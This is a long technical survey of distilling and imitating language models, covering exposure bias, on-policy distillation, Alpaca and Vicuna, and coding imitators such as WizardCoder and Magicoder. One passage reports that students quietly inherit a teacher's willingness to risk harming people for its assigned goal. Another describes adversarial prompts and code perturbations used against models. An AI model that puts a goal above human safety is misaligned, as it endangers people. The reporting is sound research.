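During fine-tuning, the student predicts each token from text that the teacher wrote. In use, it continues its own text. If it makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it must continue from text that its training didn't cover, which makes another mistake more likely. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

The student's errors matter most on long tasks. If it makes an error at each step with probability $\varepsilon$, errors are independent and a single one ruins the task, the student completes a task of $T$ steps with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. With an error rate of 1%, it completes 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and fewer than 1% of 500-step tasks.

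That calculation keeps the error rate constant, so it leaves out the mismatch itself. In the worst case, a student that has gone wrong once gets every later step wrong too. The expected number of wrong steps is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

as long as $\varepsilon T$ is small. With an error rate of 0.1%, a task of 100 steps has about 5 wrong steps, where a constant error rate would give 0.1. Doubling the length to 200 steps raises the number to about 19. In 2011, Ross and colleagues derived a bound of this kind, proportional to $\varepsilon T^2$, for imitation learning in general, and an online summary of *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* describes how it carries over to language models.

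Programming often tolerates more errors than either calculation assumes. Many departures from the teacher's text are harmless, such as a different variable name, and an agent can read an error message and fix its code. If the student repaired 90% of its errors, the 1% error rate would in effect be 0.1%, and it would complete 90% of the hundred-step tasks. But it has to learn how to make those repairs, which may be why Raoof and colleagues got better agents by training on trajectories with more turns. A teacher that rarely makes mistakes provides few examples of how to fix them.

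### Training on the student's own attempts

On-policy training uses text that the student has generated itself, which removes the mismatch between the text it trains on and the text it produces in use. One form is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the student generates solutions to problems and training reinforces those that pass an automatic check, such as a test suite. Its weakness is that a program of several thousand tokens receives only a single pass or fail.

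On-policy distillation scores every token the student writes. If the student gave the token probability $p$ and the teacher gives it probability $q$, the score is $\ln q - \ln p$. A token with $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.01$ scores −3.9, and one with $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.6$ scores +0.2. Raising these scores reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's on text the student writes.

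Thinking Machines illustrates the method with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because they melt, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The method gave the heaviest penalties to the words that began the wrong line of reasoning, and none to the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from what came before.

On-policy distillation can also take less computation than reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Qwen team reported that a small model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after ordinary imitation. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. But on-policy distillation requires a strong teacher, and the 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher.

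An imitator of a closed model can't do this exactly because it lacks the teacher's probabilities. *Personalised Distillation* (Chen, Saha and colleagues, 2023) introduced an approximation for programming that needs only text. The researchers had ChatGPT write programming tasks with solutions and test inputs, and kept about 10,000 tasks whose solutions ran successfully. The student attempted each one. If its program failed the tests, the researchers gave ChatGPT the program and the error message, and asked for a correct version that stayed as close as possible to the student's approach. They kept the correction only if it passed the tests.

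A student with six billion parameters failed about 6,500 tasks, and these failures yielded about 3,300 usable corrections for $5.50. The researchers trained one copy of the student on the corrections, a second on ChatGPT's own solutions to the same 3,300 tasks, and a third on its solutions to all 10,000. On HumanEval, the first copy's pass@1 was 34.6%, compared with 31.7% for the second and 32.4% for the third. With 20 attempts per problem the gap was wider, at 60.4%, 56.8% and 49.3%. Since the first two copies trained on the same tasks, the first copy's advantage over the second must come from the corrections.

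The corrections did worse than the full set of solutions in one of 16 comparisons. On MBPP, another collection of short Python problems, a larger student had a pass@1 of 47.7% when trained on the corrections and 48.9% when trained on the full set. The researchers suspected contamination, because 18% of the MBPP test problems had a close match in the full set, while 7% had one in the corrections. When they removed the matching problems, the two students scored almost the same.

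Corrections also worked better for the student whose mistakes had prompted them. The larger student scored 36.4% on HumanEval when trained on a dataset built around its own errors, but 33.0% when the dataset was built around the smaller student's errors, as one would expect if the mismatch is the problem. The number of examples still mattered. With about 5,000 examples, the method raised the open-weight model StarCoder from 33.6% to 45.8%, while WizardCoder, trained on 78,000 ordinary examples, reached 57.3%.

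In the later *Smaller but Better*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) had the teacher write deliberately faulty solutions alongside correct ones and trained the student to prefer the correct ones. The teacher then set new questions based on how the student had done. They reported beating Personalised Distillation by about 30% in average pass@1.

### Several teachers for one student

A company that owns its teacher models can use on-policy distillation to combine them. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) began with a single fine-tuned model and used reinforcement learning to train separate copies to specialise in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. Finally, the original model attempted problems from all three fields, and the specialist in each field scored its tokens.

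They also tried ordinary imitation of the same specialists, which shows what on-policy training adds. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, the student began at 35.8% and the specialist scored 51.2%. Imitation brought the student to 45.8%, closing 65% of the gap, and on-policy distillation brought it to 50.4%, closing 95%. Imitation alone closed the whole gap in instruction following. The software tasks could run to 50 turns, so the difference between software repair and instruction following fits the theory of compounding errors, though the two fields differ in other ways.

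Xiaomi used the method in its MiMo-V2-Flash model, and according to *MOPD-Router* (2026), the makers of GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 have adopted it too. *Open-MOPD* (2026) found that a student trained this way fell short of its specialists by more in some fields than in others, even when every prompt went to the right teacher. One reason is that fields with longer answers contribute more tokens and so take up more of the training.

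### When a stronger teacher is worse

A student can be too weak to benefit from a much stronger teacher, a problem researchers call the capacity gap. Li, Yue and colleagues measured it by training students of different sizes on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. In one comparison, the solutions came from teachers with 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. In another, both teachers had 32 billion parameters, but one wrote short solutions and the other wrote long ones with more self-examination. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for students from the Qwen2.5 family.

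| Student's parameters | 3-billion teacher | 72-billion teacher | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.4 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 33.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.7 | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| 7 billion | 42.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| 32 billion | 53.0 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 73.0 |

The smallest student did better with the smaller teacher, and students with up to three billion parameters did better with short reasoning. Students with seven billion or more did better with the larger teacher and long reasoning. Specialisation also matters, since a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model had less trouble with long reasoning than a general model of the same size. Mixing long and short reasoning can also help. The three-billion-parameter student scored 45.9 when a fifth of its examples contained long reasoning and the rest contained short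 reasoning.

On-policy distillation has a similar problem, which depends less on size than on how differently the two models write. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger Qwen model as the teacher. The specialist had raised the student's score on AIME 2026 from 54.5% to 65.3%, but the larger model lowered it to 51.6%. The larger model gave low probabilities to much of what the student wrote, so nearly all the feedback was negative.

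*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a small student model that had already improved through reinforcement learning. When it was distilled towards a larger model that scored slightly higher, it fell back to about the level it had reached before the reinforcement learning. Using a weaker teacher, the student's own earlier version, had almost exactly the same effect. The student copied the larger model's way of reasoning but did not gain its higher score.

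Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's text beforehand made the two models write more alike and rescued some on-policy distillation runs that otherwise failed. But the teacher's feedback became less reliable later in an answer. This limits the method on long tasks, where exposure bias is most harmful.

Another approach is to train the teacher to write more like the student, as *TeacherGRPO* (2026) describes. This requires access to the teacher's weights, so someone copying a closed model can only rewrite its answers or select from them.

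### Imitation and reinforcement learning

It is hard to tell from pass@1 whether training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

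Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) beat their starting models when each had one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. During one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The pattern also held on three programming benchmarks, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass every test.

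Yue and colleagues got a different result from imitation. They tested a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning traces from its much larger R1. This student solved more problems than its base model however many attempts they allowed. They conclude that a teacher can supply new ways of reasoning, while the RLVR methods they tested mostly made existing ones more reliable. This is good evidence against the strong form of the superficial alignment hypothesis, but it comes from one student, trained on about 800,000 examples and tested in mathematics. Training on a few thousand examples might only have made the base model more consistent.

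The finding about RLVR may not be a permanent limit either. One of the coding models had trained for only 832 steps on 12,000 problems, and Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that longer training and interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum. The distinction between a new ability and an existing one is also partly a matter of degree. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts can't solve the problem in any useful sense, so raising that rate to one in ten amounts to a new ability.

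Imitation followed by RLVR works well because RLVR needs some successes to reinforce. If a model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, a batch of eight attempts has a 0.8% chance of containing a success. If imitation first raises the rate to 10%, the chance is 57%. During RLVR, the student learns from its own successes, so its teacher's ability no longer limits it.

Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argued in June 2026 that this head start is helpful but not necessary. DeepSeek had already trained a reasoning model with RLVR alone, and a developer can also sample many answers from its own model, keep the correct ones and train on those, though this takes more computation. Millidge thinks the real obstacles include building varied practice environments and reliable checks. Zyphra trains on other models' outputs, so he knows the practice well but also has an interest in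 defending it.

Lambert likewise describes imitation as the first stage of a long process and expects its share of the final performance to keep shrinking as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. He thinks it is probably most useful when a developer enters a field where its own models are still weak, such as advanced physics.

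## Results for general conversation

### Alpaca and Vicuna

In early 2023, Meta released a family of base models called LLaMA to researchers. They were stronger than any models outsiders had been able to train further, but they often failed to follow instructions. Within weeks, two university groups had each spent a few hundred dollars turning LLaMA models into chatbots by training them on text from OpenAI's models.

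Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford built the chatbot *Alpaca* by training the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and answers from text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. Five of the students who built Alpaca compared the two models' answers to prompts that included requests for emails and social media posts, without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The result surprised the group, who warned that the test was small and not very diverse. They also noticed that Alpaca gave false information more readily than text-davinci-003. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, though the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

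The result was much less favourable with a different judge. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, trained a LLaMA model of the same size on Alpaca's data and had GPT-4 compare its answers with text-davinci-003's on 805 prompts. The LLaMA model won only 21% of the time.

The second chatbot was Vicuna, which a team from five universities made by training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared on ShareGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reported that the chatbot had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The team based this figure on answers to 80 questions, which GPT-4 scored out of ten. Vicuna received 638 points in total and ChatGPT 693, so Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. The team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", but people repeated the result more widely than that caveat.

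The percentage is hard to interpret because GPT-4 gave fairly high marks to poor answers. When GPT-4 compared LLaMA, without further training, with Vicuna, LLaMA received 513 points and Vicuna 694. By the same arithmetic, LLaMA would have 74% of Vicuna's quality and so about 68% of ChatGPT's. Vicuna's total also varied from 638 to 704, depending on which model it was compared with. Some questions were about programming and mathematics, which the team said GPT-4 was not very good at judging.

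### A test of broad and targeted imitation

Many people concluded from such results that companies with closed models would soon lose their advantage. In May 2023, Gudibande and colleagues tested this by training their own imitations of ChatGPT. They started from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion), and used between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of training data.

The dataset for broad imitation, ShareGPT-Mix, contained about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. The dataset for local imitation, NQ-Synthetic, contained 6,000 questions with answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions about the kinds of people and things that have Wikipedia articles. ChatGPT was repeatedly shown five questions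 with answers, drawn from a set of ten, and asked to write similar ones.

About 70 crowd workers compared the broad imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority decided. They judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The ratings soon stopped rising as the researchers added data, but kept rising with the size of the base model. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends but favored ChatGPT slightly more.

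The benchmarks gave a very different picture. As the researchers added broad imitation data, scores stayed flat or fell on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), on HumanEval and on Natural Questions. The Natural Questions scores also allow a comparison with targeted data:

| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| ShareGPT-Mix | 10 | 15 |
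| NQ-Synthetic | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. For the larger model, the shares of the gap closed are therefore

$$\frac{15-20}{31-20} = -45\% \quad\text{with broad data and}\quad \frac{27-20}{31-20} = 64\% \quad\text{with targeted data.}$$

For the smaller model they are −50% and 36%.

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that copying one behaviour is far more feasible than copying everything, and these numbers support that conclusion. But the targeted data probably didn't teach the students many of ChatGPT's facts, because 6,000 short answers can cover only a few of the facts in a separate set of test questions. More likely, the data trained LLaMA to give brief answers using facts it had already learned.

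The drop with broad data may also be partly due to format. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches a reference answer exactly, so a student model that has learned to reply in full sentences may be marked wrong even when its answer contains the right fact. The researchers suspect a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

A revised version of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) added a test of summarising news articles, on which broad imitation did help. On a measure of word overlap with reference summaries, the larger base model scored 27.3 and ChatGPT 39.9. Training on the broad ShareGPT-Mix data raised the model's score to 30.7, closing 27% of the gap, and training on ChatGPT's summaries raised it to 33.6, closing 50%. For the smaller model, broad data closed 37% of the gap,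 almost as much as the 40% closed by targeted data. The revised paper still states that broad imitation improved none of its benchmarks, which these scores contradict, but its conclusion is softer. The first version called imitation a false promise outright, while the second allows that it can teach models to follow instructions and avoid toxic answers.

### Copied style and mistaken raters

Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the students matched ChatGPT's style to explain why people liked models that did poorly on benchmarks. The last column of the table compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which shows roughly how close a perfect copy would come.

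| Comparison with ChatGPT's answer | LLaMA | Student, 20 million tokens | Student, 150 million tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a list when ChatGPT's does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT's does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

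If the last column counts as the teacher's score, training on 150 million tokens closed 97% of the gap between the students and the teacher in the use of lists, 94% in length and 77% in word choice. The students fully matched the teacher's authoritative tone after 20 million tokens, but their accuracy improved much more slowly.

In one example, the researchers asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Both ChatGPT and the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly right, but the imitation model's was wrong throughout. For example, it claimed that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, although standard REINFORCE has no critic. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject would have to judge the two answers mostly by how they read.

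Vicuna shows the same discrepancy on a larger scale. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) rates chatbots using 42,000 votes by members of the public, who put questions to two anonymous chatbots and chose the better answer. It also gives the chatbots' marks out of ten from GPT-4 and their scores on MMLU.

| Measure | LLaMA-13B | Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
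| Public votes (Elo rating) | 826 | 1,061 | 1,130 | 77% |
| GPT-4's marks | 2.61 | 6.39 | 7.94 | 71% |
| MMLU | 47.0 | 52.1 | 70.0 | 22% |

An Elo deficit of 69 points means that Vicuna would win about $1/(1+10^{69/400}) = 40\%$ of votes against GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Yet it had closed less than a quarter of the gap on MMLU. Part of this difference between votes and test scores is legitimate, since people who use a chatbot want clear answers and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure clarity. But voters who can't tell whether an answer is true will reward a clear answer even when it is false.

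Using a model as the judge instead of people doesn't solve the problem. LMSYS reported that GPT-4 agreed with human judgments more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other, but this is evidence of accuracy only if the people are right. LMSYS also noted that model judges may favour longer answers and their own answers, regardless of quality. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 13-billion-parameter models trained on different datasets, the models' win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in their answers. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on ShareGPT conversations won 70.5% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003. A model five times the size, trained on a mixture of datasets, won only 61.8%, though it did better on most of the benchmarks.

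Wang and colleagues also recruited 18 researchers and students as raters, whose judgments mostly agreed with GPT-4's. One exception was the ranking of a seven-billion-parameter model trained partly on GPT outputs and a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data. With GPT-4 as the judge, the smaller model won 48.6% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003 and the larger one won 43.4%. But the human raters, who judged each answer by itself, found more of the larger model's answers acceptable, with no significant errors.

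### Programming in the broad imitations

Gudibande and colleagues list coding among the abilities that imitation failed to improve, because HumanEval scores didn't rise as the amount of broad imitation data increased. Their evidence on programming is weaker than their evidence on other abilities. They estimated that 16% of ShareGPT prompts were about coding, based on eight of the 50 prompts they read, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29%.

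They also removed coding prompts from the human ratings because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably, so the 70% figure doesn't cover programming. Their strongest finding was that targeted imitation works much better than broad imitation, but they didn't test this on code, since they trained no student model on programming data alone. WizardCoder, which was trained only on programming tasks, reached 57.3% on HumanEval that year.

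Wang and colleagues found that training on broad data improved programming slightly. They gave models ten attempts at each HumanEval problem. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA solved 28.6% of the problems before training on ShareGPT conversations and 34.1% afterwards. ChatGPT solved 88.4%, so the training closed 9% of the gap. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA improved from 46.9% to 56.2%, closing 22%. Narrowing the training data to programming wasn't enough to do better. The 13-billion-parameter model solved 34.2% after training on Code Alpaca's 20,000 simple programming tasks, about the same as after training on the conversations, and 36.6% after training on GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's general prompts.

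### Objections and richer explanations

Gudibande and colleagues concede several weaknesses in their experiments. Contamination might have inflated ChatGPT's scores, which would make the gap look wider than it was. Their data collection was simple, and choosing prompts more carefully might have made imitation more effective. They also used the teacher only to produce text for the student to imitate, although a developer could have it judge the student's answers and use those judgments for reinforcement learning.

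Wang and colleagues also objected that the results depend heavily on the dataset. They trained LLaMA-13B on 12 datasets and argued from the varied results that imitation can bring significant gains if the data covers enough skills. Training on ShareGPT conversations raised the model's MMLU score from 42.3 to 49.3 and its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 14.5 to 27.0. ChatGPT scored 67.9 and 76.0, so the training closed 27% of the gap on MMLU and 20% on GSM8K.

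Those gains may not come entirely from the teacher's outputs. Wang and colleagues put no solved examples in their MMLU prompts, whereas Gudibande and colleagues used five, so part of the gain may come only from learning the format. Flan V2, a collection of older language tasks with human-written instructions and no ChatGPT text, raised the MMLU score to 50.6, slightly more than ShareGPT did.

Training on a dataset of human-written step-by-step reasoning raised the GSM8K score to 40.0, the highest of any dataset, compared with 27.0 for ShareGPT. This suggests that the ShareGPT conversations lacked something useful for mathematics. However, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to text-davinci-003 in only 6% of comparisons, one of the lowest win rates.

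In June 2023, researchers at Microsoft trained Orca, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, on step-by-step explanations they had requested from ChatGPT and GPT-4, rather than on answers that users had shared. They reported large gains over Vicuna on reasoning benchmarks. This suggested that the weakness of earlier imitation models came partly from what people asked the teacher models for. It doesn't contradict Gudibande and colleagues, who had said that more and better data might change their result. Later work took Orca's approach much further by training on reasoning traces.

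### Which conclusions have held up

The finding about base models has held up best. Gudibande and colleagues argued that a better base model helps more than additional imitation data, using size as a stand-in for quality. Wang and colleagues separated quality from size by training several models of about seven billion parameters on the same mixture of data. The average score across their benchmarks was 26.2 for Pythia, 38.3 for LLaMA and 45.7 for LLaMA-2, which Meta had trained on twice as much text as LLaMA. LLaMA-2 also scored slightly higher than the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, which scored 45.2.

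The claim that broad imitation improves style but hardly any abilities has held up less well, because it rested on weak base models and on conversations with little reasoning in them. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) took three instruction-following models with seven or eight billion parameters and trained them on correct, step-by-step answers to at most 16,364 science and engineering questions. Nearly all the resulting students improved on unseen questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the gains extended to eight subjects outside science and engineering. Because the starting models could already answer questions, learning the format is a less likely explanation for the gains.

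The improvement was still uneven. Most scores barely changed on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, or on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Many of the training questions came from MMLU-Pro, so the student models did best on the kind of test they had been trained on. This is close to the original conclusion that imitation helps mainly with what the data covers, although the data no longer has to cover each subject tested.

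Gains in one ability can also hide losses in another. Wang and colleagues' largest ShareGPT model improved by 9.3 points in programming, but its score on questions in 11 languages fell from 56.8 to 31.6. Longer answers may explain part of that fall, since the test rewards overlap with a short reference answer. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026), a position paper, argues that researchers too often assume a student has kept an ability because it matches the teacher on one main score.

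Besides style, students easily copy a teacher's willingness to put people at risk. Tang and Yen made two versions of the same teacher, which were about equally good at reasoning. They trained one to accept a risk of harming people when this served its assigned goal, and the other to avoid that risk. The students saw only the teachers' correct answers to ordinary questions. In a series of scenarios that required a choice between an operational goal and human safety, the cautious teacher's student chose the safer option 58.7% of the time, and the other teacher's student did so 31.0% of the time. The two teachers would have chosen different tokens at only about 2% of positions in the training text, often on ordinary words, so a human reader probably wouldn't notice what the student was picking up.

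### Measuring resemblance

By 2025, so many models had trained on other models' text that researchers began measuring resemblance across the field. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used two tests. In the first, a language model compared each model's answers with those of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, and scored their similarity in style, logic and content from 1 to 5. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24. Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored 4.17 and DeepSeek-V3 4.10, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.74 and Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 3.63.

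The second test used adversarial prompts to elicit false answers about who had made each model. Qwen-Max's output sometimes identified it as Claude, and output from the base version of a small Qwen model often identified it as GPT. Lee and colleagues conclude that most well-known models show a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Google's Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as exceptions.

The similarity scores are weak evidence of who copied whom. They fall in a narrow range, and good answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, especially in mathematics. A model trained on another's outputs can also score as less similar to it than two supposedly unrelated models score to each other. Lee and colleagues tested models that DeepSeek openly trained on the outputs of R1. The larger students resembled R1 more than the smaller ones did, but even the 32-billion-parameter student scored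 only 3.77 for similarity to R1 on mathematics problems. On the same problems, a Gemini model scored 4.43 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview, though Lee and colleagues count Gemini among the models with little distillation.

A model's misstating its identity is also ambiguous evidence that it was trained on another model's outputs. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B misidentified itself in 21% of attempts and the chat version in none, presumably because the developers had taught the chat version its name. Base models are also trained on a great deal of ChatGPT's text from the web, whether or not anyone collected it on purpose. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that 7 of 27 models misstated their identity, and attributed this to hallucination because the models' outputs were otherwise quite different. But that difference rules out only wholesale copying,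 since a model that took a small part of its training data from a rival could still write very differently from it.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, tested how well similarity identifies a teacher when the true teacher is known. They trained small models on the outputs of three teachers, kept the 19 students that had improved, and tried to pick each one's teacher from four candidates, where guessing would be right a quarter of the time. When they compared the meaning of the answers, they identified the teacher for every student of a Llama model, but for only one in six students of a Qwen model and none of the six students of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS.

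Comparing each student with an earlier version of itself worked far better. For each candidate teacher, the researchers measured how much the probability of the teacher's text had risen from the earlier version to the later one. The candidate with the largest increase was the actual teacher for all 19 students. However, the method requires the student's token probabilities and assumes that the student had only one teacher.

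## Imitation models for short programs

Imitation models for programming have existed since 2023. The early ones learned from OpenAI's models and wrote short programs, usually a single function. By the end of that year, the best of them scored about as well as ChatGPT on HumanEval. Those scores are now outdated, but the experiments behind them help to show how much of a student's ability comes from its teacher's code and how much its base model already had.

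### Copying three narrow tasks

Li and colleagues tried to copy three abilities of OpenAI's text-davinci-003: writing Python from a description, translating Java into C#, and summarising code in a sentence. They sent it between 2,000 and 10,000 queries per task. The models they trained to imitate it, CodeT5 and CodeBERT, were small even for 2023, with 220 million and 125 million parameters.

The researchers prompted the teacher with the bare question, with a few worked examples added, or with an instruction to think step by step. The choice mattered a great deal. In translation, CodeT5 scored 72.2 after training on answers to prompts with examples, but 36.3 after training on answers to bare questions. For both teacher and students, the researchers reported the best of the three results.

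They concluded that the students surpassed the teacher by 10.33% on average, but they never ran the students' programs. They scored summaries with BLEU and programs with CodeBLEU, a similar measure that also compares program structure and data flow. Both measure resemblance to a reference answer, not whether a program works.

The table gives their scores. The last two columns are for copies of CodeT5 trained without the teacher. One trained on a public dataset's existing answers to the same inputs, and the other on an equal number of examples from the dataset used for the test.

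| Task | Teacher | CodeT5 | CodeBERT | CodeT5, public answers | CodeT5, test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python | 27.5 | 24.8 | 18.6 | 11.5 | 24.2 |
| Java to C# | 69.2 | 72.2 | 68.6 | 27.2 | 84.3 |
| Summarising | 12.9 | 17.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 | 19.0 |

CodeT5 scored 10% below the teacher in writing Python, 4% above it in translation and 37% above it in summarising, so its average advantage comes almost entirely from the summaries. The teacher's summaries lost points for being wordy. For one function, the reference summary was "Patch a resource", while the teacher wrote a full sentence about checking access and updating data. CodeBERT scored about 8% below the teacher on average. Both students did worse than the teacher at writing new programs, which is the closest of the three tasks to what people usually mean by coding ability.

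Training on the teacher's answers more than doubled CodeT5's scores in writing and translation compared with training on the public answers. But data from the right source did about as well or better without any teacher, which suggests that the teacher mainly made up for a shortage of suitable examples.

Li and colleagues also used a copy to attack its teacher. They looked for small changes to a program that don't affect its behaviour but make the teacher summarise it wrongly, such as replacing `x` with `x*x/x`. Because they could inspect the copy's internal workings, they could see which parts of a program it was most sensitive to. About 9.5% of the altered programs they found this way misled text-davinci-003 on all three attempts, compared with at most 1.1% for three earlier methods.

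### WizardCoder and the choice of baseline

Other imitation projects in 2023 tested their models by running the programs they wrote. Code Alpaca, the first widely used dataset for training such models, grew from 21 hand-written tasks into about 20,000 model-written ones. Luo and colleagues expanded it to about 78,000 examples, using Evol-Instruct to make the tasks harder step by step and GPT-3.5 to answer them. They then trained two open-weight models that had already learned from large amounts of code. On HumanEval, StarCoder (15 billion parameters) rose from 33.6% to 57.3%, and CodeLlama-Python (34 billion) rose from 53.7% to 71.5%.

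The gap between the students and their teacher depends on which score is used for ChatGPT. *WizardCoder* lists it at 48.1% in the main results table, a figure from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, and at 73.2% elsewhere, from a later test of the API.

| | WizardCoder 15B | WizardCoder 34B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.6 | 53.7 |
| Student | 57.3 | 71.5 |
| Gap closed if ChatGPT scores 48.1 | 163% | none to close |
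| Gap closed if ChatGPT scores 73.2 | 60% | 91% |

Against the lower baseline, the smaller student far surpasses its teacher, and the larger student's base model was already ahead before training. Both students fall short of the higher baseline, which is fairer because GPT-3.5 wrote the training data through the same API. The comparison is still imperfect because the students' scores are averages over 200 attempts per problem, while ChatGPT's comes from a single attempt. When the larger student also had a single attempt, it scored 73.2%, the same as ChatGPT.

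Luo and colleagues also reported that the larger student beat ChatGPT on HumanEval+, which has the same 164 problems but many more tests for each. The scores were 64.6% and 63.4%, a difference of two problems. Wei and colleagues' comparison used a November 2023 version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which scored 65.9% and beat the student by two problems. With so few problems, a score near 65% has a standard error of almost four percentage points, so neither result shows that one model was better.

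The smaller WizardCoder's score is also uncertain. Luo and colleagues reported 59.8% on HumanEval with one attempt per problem, whereas Wei and colleagues took a score of 51.9% from a public leaderboard. Different prompts or model versions might explain the gap, but eight points is a large share of the improvement the imitators were trying to measure.

### Magicoder and phi-1

Wei and colleagues' Magicoder shows that much smaller students could reach similar scores. They trained the seven-billion-parameter CodeLlama-Python on 75,000 problems and solutions that ChatGPT had written when prompted with snippets of real code, which raised its score on HumanEval+ from 34.1% to 55.5%. Further training on about 110,000 examples from an open reproduction of Evol-Instruct brought it to 66.5%, one problem ahead of ChatGPT. GPT-4 had written most of the answers in that second dataset, so the final student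 had learned partly from a stronger model than ChatGPT.

These students did much worse on MBPP+, a stricter version of the MBPP collection. The table uses Wei and colleagues' scores, in which ChatGPT gets 65.9% on HumanEval+ and 69.4% on MBPP+.

| Student | HumanEval+, before and after | Gap to ChatGPT closed | MBPP+, before and after | Gap to ChatGPT closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder 15B | 29.3 → 45.1 | 43% | 46.1 → 50.6 | 19% |
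| WizardCoder 34B | 42.7 → 64.6 | 94% | 52.9 → 59.9 | 42% |
| Magicoder 7B, first dataset | 34.1 → 55.5 | 67% | 45.4 → 52.6 | 30% |
| Magicoder 7B, both datasets | 34.1 → 66.5 | 102% | 45.4 → 56.6 | 47% |

In every row, the student closed less than half as much of the gap on MBPP+ as on HumanEval+. The improvement was smaller still on DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data science problems that require particular software libraries. The first Magicoder dataset raised the score from 28.0% to 29.9%, and Luo and colleagues' data raised StarCoder's from 26.0% to 29.2%. The HumanEval results alone therefore overstate how much of ChatGPT's programming ability these students acquired.

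The gains extended beyond Python. Across eight other programming languages, the larger WizardCoder averaged 45.8%, compared with 36.4% for its base model. This 9.4-point gain is about half its improvement on HumanEval.

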